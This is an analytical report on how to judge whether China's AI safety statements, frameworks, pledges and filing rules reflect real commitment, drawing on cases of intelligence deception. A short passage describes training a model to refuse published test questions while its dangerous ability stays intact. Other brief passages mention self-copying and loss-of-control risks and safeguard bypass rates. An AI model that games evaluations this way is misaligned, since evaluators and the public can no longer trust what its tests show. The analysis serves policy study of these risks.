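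George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out why nobody had warned of India's 1998 nuclear tests. Jeremiah concluded that intelligence analysts and policymakers had assumed India's new government would weigh the downsides of a test as Americans would. India's concealment worked better because few people in Washington were expecting a test. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, told DNA India that the surprise was partly an American failure and partly a success for Indian secrecy. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* adds that official reviews of the missed warnings in 1974, when India first tested, and in 1998 reached much the same conclusions.

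Vajpayee's statement was true, even though nothing bound him to tell the truth. An analyst who dismisses every such statement can miss an accurate one, particularly when it goes against the speaker's interest in secrecy.

### Xi Jinping's pledges of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. On the same visit, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a group of disputed reefs in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands.

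Nine months after the hacking pledge, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. The evidence came largely from FireEye, an American security company. It counted more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

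However, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. The company had tracked 72 groups since early 2013 and identified 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. It attributed the decline to several causes. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

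An observer who compared only the months before and after the agreement would have given it too much credit for the decline. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi arrived in Washington and suggested that someone may have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, that small drop was staged, but the underlying decline was real.

FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to no more than $728 million, though a company with disappointing sales might also welcome an outside explanation for them. More seriously, FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks, so its count would have fallen whether hackers had stopped or had become better at hiding.

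The hacking did not stop altogether. Thirteen Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them gathered data on navigation software from an American technology company, but even that did not clearly breach the pledge, which did not cover ordinary espionage. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye could not see who eventually used the data. FireEye also doubted that the government directed all the groups to the same degree, since contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals were active alongside official units.

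In 2018, American officials began to say openly that China was breaking the 2015 agreement. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China rejected the charges. The indictment came a little over three years after Xi made the pledge, and the public evidence still doesn't show whether he meant it at the time.

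The islands were much easier to watch. A Chinese spokesperson had said in 2014 that the construction was mainly to improve working and living conditions for the people stationed there. Commercial satellites recorded runways and large hangars on three of the islands. In December 2016, fifteen months after Xi's statement, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns and other close-range defences on all seven Chinese outposts. In 2018 American media, citing intelligence assessments, reported that China had also installed missiles.

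Beijing replied that these were defensive installations on its own territory. Xi had not said what would count as militarisation, and he had described an intention rather than accepting a limit. He may have misled Obama, meant something narrower than his listeners assumed, or changed his mind. The images showed what China had built, but not which of these explanations was right.

### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

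China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996. In a speech on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of testing one on 22 June 2020. He also claimed that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock that reaches distant instruments (speech text in Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).

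The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), responded the same day. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited that finding in his denial (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He said it fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless and accused Washington of looking for a pretext to resume its own tests. But a successfully muffled test would have registered below 500 tonnes, so the finding is weak evidence against DiNanno's specific claim.

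On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he traced to Lop Nur, China's test site about 450 miles away. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events, twelve seconds apart. Its coordinates place them nearly 60 kilometres from each other. It said it could not tell with confidence from these data what had caused them.

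Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, quotes the conclusion of NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. NORSAR found that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of earlier events in the same area. The method produced thirty candidate events, twelve of them on 22 June, where the official catalogue for the area had only one. Most fell during working hours, which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov identified none of them as a nuclear test and considered the one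 catalogued event too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

Sources also disagree about how well decoupling would work at Lop Nur. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70, but that rock would give a factor of only 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in rock. China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. However, Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the site geologically suitable because it lies in a salt lake. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area between satellite images from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They point out that China could have used another part of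 the site, or left no signs visible by satellite.

China has made it harder to check the allegation that it conducted a nuclear test. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the State Department had already complained in 2020 about China blocking access to seismic sensors. Refusing access is denial in the intelligence sense. A government with a test to hide is somewhat more likely to refuse, but a government with other military secrets at the site would have refused too.

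The accuser's motives also matter. In October 2025 President Donald Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so evidence of a Chinese test was useful to his administration. But American suspicion predated his statement. Tate (2020) reported a State Department warning about activity at Lop Nur in April 2020, two months before the alleged test. Officials may have had good secret evidence all along, or their earlier suspicion may have influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous signal.

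An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American scientists set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to learn how to detect small nuclear tests better. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that China allegedly conducts. More than six years after the event, the public evidence neither proves nor rules out a test.

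### What carries over to AI

Applying these cases to AI requires inference, and the most obvious difference is that there is little to photograph. China could not arm the Spratlys without putting guns where satellites could see them, and Biopreparat needed fermenters and test chambers. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model and deletes the result leaves nothing for a satellite to see. Satellites can still find large data centres, but the images don't show whether the developer is careful.

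This makes insiders more valuable as sources. Pasechnik could tell visitors what the buildings were for, and an engineer who had attended release meetings could say whether a failed safety test had ever delayed a model. Insiders can exaggerate, particularly if a foreign government is rewarding them, so their claims are most useful when they point to something others can check.

Open-weight models give outsiders a kind of access that Meselson's team waited years to get. A laboratory in another country can test whether one helps with pathogens or cyberattacks without getting a visa or accepting a guided tour, and other laboratories can repeat the test and compare results, which nobody could do with Compound 19.

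An evaluator that publishes every test question shows developers exactly what it looks for, much as the imagery of 1995 showed India what satellites could see. A developer could then train its model to refuse those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some questions private, but this makes it harder for developers to check whether the evaluation was fair.

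The 2015 pledges suggest two checks on any promise about AI. An analyst can ask for a definition of the key word before relying on it, because "safety" is at least as open to argument as "militarisation" was. The analyst can also find out what a company was doing before it signed. If a developer was already testing its models for biological misuse a year before its public pledge, continued testing is little evidence that the pledge changed anything.

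The dispute over Lop Nur is relevant to reports that nobody has found a hidden AI programme. Such a report is reassuring only to the extent that the search was likely to find a programme if one existed. Testing a company's open-weight models, however thoroughly, has almost no chance of revealing a more capable model that the company has kept for itself.

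## Who in China might stage or hide AI safety work, and why?

In his keynote at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, quotes this line in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Analysts can explain the speech and China's other visible safety activity in at least five ways.

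Chinese leaders may be serious about AI safety and willing to make sacrifices for it. Alternatively, sincere experts may lack the power to make ministries and companies act. Companies and agencies may each be acting to gain standing or comply with a rule, with no central plan. The state may be staging safety work to create a false impression. Or much of the real work may be hidden because developers and institutes don't publish it.

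The predictions below are inferences from these definitions.

| Explanation | What an analyst would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Safety wins some conflicts with growth, for example when a ministry holds back a popular model | Developers release models unchanged after bad test results and no official objects |
| Divided | Professors publish good research and warnings that rarely affect a release | Experts win binding rules that companies opposed |
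| Reputational | Activity follows rewards such as foreign customers or a filing deadline, and varies between organisations | Organisations keep up expensive safety work that nobody rewards or requires |
| Staged | Rival bodies tell foreigners the same story on central instructions, and say something else at home | Officials pass up cheap chances to impress foreigners |
| Hidden | Authorities restrict staff and data, and occasionally a test result leaks | Former employees say that the tests never took place |

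Several of these can be true at once. A professor may sincerely fear losing control of AI while a company copies his framework to please its customers, so it helps to consider each organisation separately.

### How far the experts' influence reaches

Most of MIRI's evidence consists of speeches and declarations, which a government can produce with little effort. Documents that the Communist Party writes for its own officials are more informative. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) examines the decision of the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The decision called for a system to supervise AI safety in a passage on public safety, alongside food, drugs and biosecurity. A separate section covered AI-generated content. Party leaders therefore seem to have had large-scale threats in mind, although an official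 explainer mentioned jobs and privacy and left out the catastrophic risks that worry Western researchers.

Sheehan also shows how the idea reached China's top leaders. In 2021 Wen Gao, a laboratory director who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning of catastrophe if a self-improving system escaped control. That September, a committee advising the science ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the same request in October 2023.

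But getting a phrase into a leader's speech is easier than stopping a product. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the internet regulator drafted a rule in 2023 requiring all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, then softened it after scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The scholars had real influence, but they wanted roughly what the companies wanted. A case in which safety experts prevailed over the companies would be much stronger evidence against the divided explanation.

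### Two accounts of one conference

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin both reported on the 2026 conference for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. A leading safety researcher joked on the sidelines that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". When Triolo attended in 2025, visitors were still asking where China's AI safety institute was. A year later he saw laboratories, institutes and standards bodies working as a maturing network, and concluded that China had largely settled whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

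Graylin heard developers complain that the existing rules were already a burden. They paid little attention to biological or chemical misuse, and most did not treat loss of control as a priority. He expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese officials, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. That forecast fits awkwardly with a keynote in which Xi himself had raised loss of control.

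Triolo and Graylin looked at different organisations, and Triolo was comparing 2026 with 2025 while Graylin was describing current practice. Testing institutes can improve a great deal in a year without changing how companies release models. "Groundbreaking" may also be a little strong, since Xi had already asked for human control in his 2023 initiative. In the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke noted, as a more specific change, that Xi distinguished risks "internal" to AI systems from "external" ones. This roughly matches the Western distinction between systems that escape control and people who misuse them.

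The companies Graylin describes best fit the reputational explanation. The institutes Triolo describes fit the divided explanation, and would fit the serious one if developers had to act on their findings. Neither man describes anything that only staging could explain, but a conference is a poor place to look for staging because the hosts choose most of what visitors see. When British and American inspectors toured Biopreparat in 1991, they relied on Pasechnik to tell them what their hosts had left out.

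### Reasons to overstate safety

The most obvious motive for staging safety work is relief from American restrictions. Graylin says Chinese firms pressed harder for removal from export-control lists than for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own listings, and a reputation for careful testing might help them.

The wish for chips can also lead a company to understate its safety work. Some developers who spoke to Graylin blamed their careless testing on a shortage of chips, and so admitted that their testing was weak. Huawei is a useful comparison because it has accepted that it will stay on the lists. If it invested heavily in safety, it would probably not be doing so in the hope of being delisted.

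Some American officials already assume that Beijing is talking to gain an advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That would give Beijing a reason to talk whether or not its leaders worried about catastrophe. Graylin accepts that China gives up little by making its offers, but he would still pursue arrangements that give outsiders something new to check, such as a jointly recognised set of tests.

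Chinese actors have a commercial as well as a diplomatic motive to seek standing abroad, particularly in the Global South. Chinese developers earn little from text models at home, according to Graylin, and increasingly depend on foreign demand. Xi used his keynote to promote the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found the commercial motive stated openly in an official expert commentary on the internet regulator's AI safety framework. In his translation, the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand globally. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke writes that the next version of the framework, issued in both Chinese and English in September 2026, was clearly aimed at Western audiences.

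An openly stated sales motive is weak evidence of deception. Carmakers publish crash-test results to sell cars, and those cars can still be safe. Still, the commentary suggests that an analyst should ask whether the framework has changed any model, because the document alone might satisfy foreign buyers.

Beijing might also exaggerate its concern to encourage American restraint. It had a chance to do so in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow down. Chinese officials could have praised the essay and promised nothing, but the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, The Straits Times). Xi visited Washington later that month, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports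 that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

This refusal is fairly good evidence against the idea that China's safety talk is a trick to slow the United States. It isn't decisive, since Amodei had described a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, which Beijing was unlikely to welcome, and President Trump had already said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The refusal also doesn't show that China is indifferent to safety. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

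Chinese commentators suspected US AI executives of staging their concern about safety. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the party-run newspaper Global Times, concluded that the executives called for a slowdown to protect their market dominance. It noted that their companies were still adding computing power and releasing new models. American sceptics similarly compare what China says about AI safety with what it does.

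### Reasons to hide weakness or strength

A developer with poor safeguards might keep quiet about them simply to avoid losing customers. Local officials may want silence too. Graylin says their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, and a scandal at the city's leading AI company could hurt all four. Schaefer thinks Beijing would respond to a major AI security incident by closing itself off, as it did with COVID-19, rather than sharing what had happened.

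The state certainly has the means to hide information. Lawfare reports that Chinese censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools or asking whether China is becoming an "AI island". But unflattering information still becomes public. Colville found a figure deep in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that users could bypass its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, publicly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worry American companies. If many Chinese developers agree with him, some may have no safety work to hide because they don't yet see a need for it.

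China might also hide strong safety work, because publishing it can reveal dangerous capabilities. To show that its safeguards work, a laboratory has to measure what a model can do without them. If the unprotected model can break into a power company's network, publishing the result would reveal to Washington that China has such a model and show rivals what is possible. A government might therefore classify the test, as it would a weapon.

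Some reported facts are consistent with this. The Carnegie history cites reports that DeepSeek employees handed over their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, and that provincial authorities screened the company's investors. In July 2026, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering export controls on advanced models, after officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most capable ones, including some that companies had not yet released. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they felt no pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. He suggested that they didn't know about the plan, that officials disagreed over it, or that it was narrower than it sounded. None of this shows that secret safety tests exist, since a government would guard a valuable model just as closely if nobody had tested it for safety.

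### Could Beijing organise a false front?

Godson and Wirtz list coherent action by many agencies among the requirements for strategic deception, and Chinese AI policy has seldom looked coherent. According to the Carnegie history, the science ministry led on AI after 2017, the internet regulator overtook it from 2020, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, then challenged the regulator. The order in which agencies sign a major regulation affects their budgets and their officials' careers. A ministry that publishes a safety document may therefore be competing with another ministry, without considering how Washington will react.

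The public record also contains inconsistencies that anyone staging it would probably have corrected. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 safety pledge but, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, was missing when companies renewed and slightly expanded it in July 2025. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Zhou Bowen and Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. A careful deceiver might allow some disagreement for realism, but an analyst who treats both agreement and disagreement as evidence of staging repeats Angleton's mistake.

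A smaller deception would be easier, because a few officials could control what a body like the China AI Safety and Development Association told visitors without involving DeepSeek. In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and it dealt mainly with foreigners. AI Frontiers gives a more ordinary explanation for the association's design, that a coalition saved the government from having to choose between rival institutions.

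Fragmentation is therefore good evidence against nationwide staging, but weak evidence against staging by one outward-facing organisation. It also counts somewhat against the serious explanation, because a government whose ministries can't keep to a false story may struggle to make them enforce a real policy. It counts less against the hidden explanation, because taking away the passports of one company's staff requires much less coordination than getting ten organisations to tell the same lie for years.

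There appears to be no public evidence, such as a leaked order, a defector's account or a court case, that Chinese authorities have directed anyone to stage AI safety work for foreign observers. Anyone who asserts central direction is therefore guessing. But the lack of evidence lowers the probability of staging only slightly, since Biopreparat showed how long a cover can last.

The nearest public case of covert deception concerns American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), the operators posed as Americans and were probably a private firm working for provincial-level government clients. OpenAI found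 no sign that they had influenced the debate. In August, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that the social network X had linked about 200 suspected Chinese accounts to similar posts, out of 200,000 accounts it had identified in influence operations.

OpenAI and X both depend on data centres, so they have an interest in discrediting opposition to them. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort by June. Even if both companies are right, a contractor can run fake accounts without help from regulators, professors or rival developers, and the posts were about electricity bills rather than China's safety record. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes the operation alongside a Capitol Hill discussion at which two Chinese safety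 scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation, but it offers no evidence that either scholar was involved with the accounts.

### Is there a Chinese tradition of deception?

Some American writers would assume deception is more likely because of Chinese strategic culture. Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Chinese hawks had taken lessons from the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, and persuaded leaders to conceal a plan to overtake the United States by 2049. He is right that Chinese military writers have valued deception since Sun Tzu. But Jude Blanchette, a specialist on Chinese politics, checked the book's references in *The Devil Is in the Footnotes* (2018) and argued that important ones did not support its claims. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had earlier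 found in *Cultural Realism* (1995) that Ming dynasty rulers tended to attack when they were strong enough, which doesn't fit the image of a civilisation that prefers trickery to force.

The Soviet Union and India hid weapons work without drawing on the Warring States tradition. Analysts also can't use a cultural tradition to work out which Chinese statements are false. Someone who accepted Pillsbury's argument would have to be more suspicious of all of them, including Beijing's blunt refusal to slow down.

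## What do Chinese frameworks, pledges and rules reveal?

The documents that foreigners cite about China's AI safety posture differ in how binding they are. Xi Jinping's statement that AI must stay under human control doesn't require any company to change anything, but a developer cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public if the internet regulator withholds approval. Most of the documents fall between these two cases. The table lists them roughly from least to most binding, and its last two columns are partly inference.

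| Document | What it commits anyone to | Who checks | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | Nothing specific, though ministries may treat them as instructions | Nobody outside the party | Some embarrassment abroad |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Nothing, because it is guidance | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company pledge (December 2024) | Signatories promise to test their models | Mostly the signatories | Nothing visible so far |
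| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | At most, the laboratory that co-wrote it | The laboratory itself | Some of its reputation |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Officials must prepare for AI incidents | Higher levels of government | Possibly an official's career |
| Filing rules for generative AI | Companies must filter data and test answers before launch | The internet regulator | The company cannot legally launch |
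| Mandatory national standards | Makers must meet technical requirements | Government regulators | The maker cannot legally sell the product |
| A comprehensive AI law | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

### Leaders' speeches

MIRI argues for believing China's leaders by compiling their statements. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button" on AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious danger that everyone ignores. In his July 2026 keynote, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

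MIRI dates China's willingness to discuss AI governance to at least 2017. The US imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in 2022, so China can't have taken up the subject only to get those controls lifted. But MIRI wants an international agreement, and its memo contains only statements that favour one. Most of the officials it quotes were addressing foreigners, and all of them answer to the same leadership, so a dozen consistent statements from them are far weaker evidence than a dozen from independent sources.

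A speech can still matter inside China if officials act on it. Two months after Xi's keynote, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But Chen may have been worried about hacking with American models rather than about risks from Chinese ones. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a threat to national security.

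In November 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Wuzhen that humans must remain in control of intelligent machines. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he also stressed China's commitment to open-source innovation. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so the two commitments may conflict for a sufficiently dangerous model. Foreign listeners would have learned more from a statement about which models should stay closed than from either commitment.

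### Voluntary frameworks

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework lists AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves among the dangers. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* reports that the framework also aims to prevent autonomous behaviour that could rival human control. These are frontier safety concerns, but no rule requires developers to address them.

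The framework could matter more later, because the same committee drafts standards that regulators use. In May 2026 its AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If one of these standards required developers to test whether a model can copy itself, and set a pass mark, it would be better evidence of seriousness than anything in the framework. An analyst can check whether phrases from the framework, such as "loss of control", appear in the standards with a test attached.

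The most detailed Chinese text on frontier safety is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. If a model crosses a red line, developers are supposed to suspend its development or release.

The framework's resemblance to Western safety policies is weak evidence for or against its sincerity. A bigger problem is that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply the framework only to its own models. It cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it, and at the end of 2025 no leading Chinese company had published a comparable policy. A report that the laboratory had crossed one of its yellow lines and delayed a model would show that the framework influences at least one developer.

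### Emergency plans

China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law also covers prevention and monitoring, so the plan gives officials duties before an incident occurs. The plan is written for Chinese officials, and there is no need to impress them with foreign safety vocabulary, so it is somewhat better evidence of the government's views than a speech in Davos.

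The plan still doesn't require developers to do anything, and "AI security incident" could mean a large data leak as easily as a system that escapes control. Evidence that officials had rehearsed their response to a system escaping control, or had named the body that would order a shutdown, would remove much of the doubt.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) describes a more specific proposal, which an expert committee published in a report at the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University jointly led the work. The committee wanted international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model releases when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. The internet regulator organises the conference, yet the official summaries of its main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded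 that experts rather than political leaders were behind the work, which fits the divided explanation.

### The company pledge

The case against reading Chinese documents as signs of frontier safety rests largely on the China Media Project's comparison of the December 2024 pledge with the standard that many of the pledge's signatories helped draft. In the pledge, the companies proposed a system for testing models during development, and the standard shows what they had to test for in practice.

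The document lists 31 risks. A body that helped draft it also helped produce sample questions that show what the political risks at the top of the list cover. The questions test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism. Negative foreign opinion of China can count as a national security risk.

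The China Media Project then asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a danger to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process'".

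This test is small, but it shows that political requirements affect the models people use, whereas safety work done only for show would have left them unchanged. The test doesn't show how the same chatbots respond to someone who wants to make a pathogen, and a model that refuses to discuss Uyghurs can also refuse to discuss anthrax. The China Media Project accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones and that the companies have their own safety benchmarks.

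The pledge and the standard also share some experts. Two scientists who worked on the standard wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan. The China Media Project sees this as a sign that the standard reflects how China understands AI safety. It also means that people who knew the international debate about catastrophic risk helped write a text that put political content first. They may have agreed with that order or lacked the power to change it.

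MIRI and the China Media Project disagree partly because MIRI collected what officials told foreigners, while the China Media Project read what regulators told companies. The instructions to companies deserve more weight, because a company that disregards them can lose access to the Chinese market. By contrast, DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the pledge in 2025, and it seems to have faced no penalty.

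### How a company files a chatbot

The filing regime is the part of Chinese AI policy that is riskiest for companies to ignore. It applies to services open to the public in China, so a company that trains a model and uses it only internally does not have to file it.

A developer that wants to launch a new chatbot must first filter the training data for illegal and harmful material and follow set methods for labelling it. The developer then writes at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates, and tests the model. Under a 2024 version of the requirements, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it was supposed to answer.

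The developer sends its self-assessment to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. If the national office approves, the developer can launch the chatbot but must keep updating its questions every month.

All of this takes up developers' staff time, delays them, and can leave them with a chatbot that foreign customers find evasive. Beijing has accepted these drawbacks for years, even while trying to catch up with American models. The filing regime is therefore strong evidence that the government will slow companies down for a kind of safety it cares about, mainly control of political content.

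Suppose, for illustration, that a government that cares about political content would set up such a regime with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio for that concern is 9. But if two governments both want to control political content and only one fears losing control of AI, each would set up the regime with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio for concern about frontier safety is 1. An analyst who initially put the probability that Beijing was serious about catastrophic risk at 0.4 should therefore not change that estimate because of the regime.

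The regime also bears on frontier safety, because a regulator that can withhold approval over a model's answers about Taiwan could do the same over its answers about pathogens without new legal powers. If Beijing hasn't added such tests, that is probably because it gives them lower priority rather than because it lacks the authority. This is only weak evidence against the serious explanation. Officials can write political questions themselves, but they would need specialists and secure facilities to test whether a model helps with a weapon. They might also run such tests without announcing them.

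Other binding rules follow the same pattern. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the internet regulator released draft rules in December 2025 for AI companions that imitate human personalities. Before the final rules took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that ByteDance and Alibaba would withdraw products. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the authorities have since moved from writing rules to supervising companies.

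In December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* reports that robots would have to let users switch off emotional interaction with one touch, and could not encourage users to depend on them. Nothing in that account concerns catastrophic risk, but the proposal and the withdrawn companions show that Chinese regulators will restrict commercially promising products over a harm they take seriously.

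### Where loss of control ranks

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT scored each risk on severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause ranked highest. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are common but not very severe. Loss of control over human-level AI ranked lower, at medium-to-low, because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

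Severity and likelihood alone don't explain this order. Suppose a data leak would do 1 unit of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of happening, while loss of control would do 1,000 units and has a 1 per cent chance. The expected harms are 0.9 and 10, so loss of control should rank first. CAICT must have ranked it lower because it gave extra weight to risks that are likely soon, or because it thought regulators could not yet do much about loss of control. A ministry with limited staff might reasonably do the same, and CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

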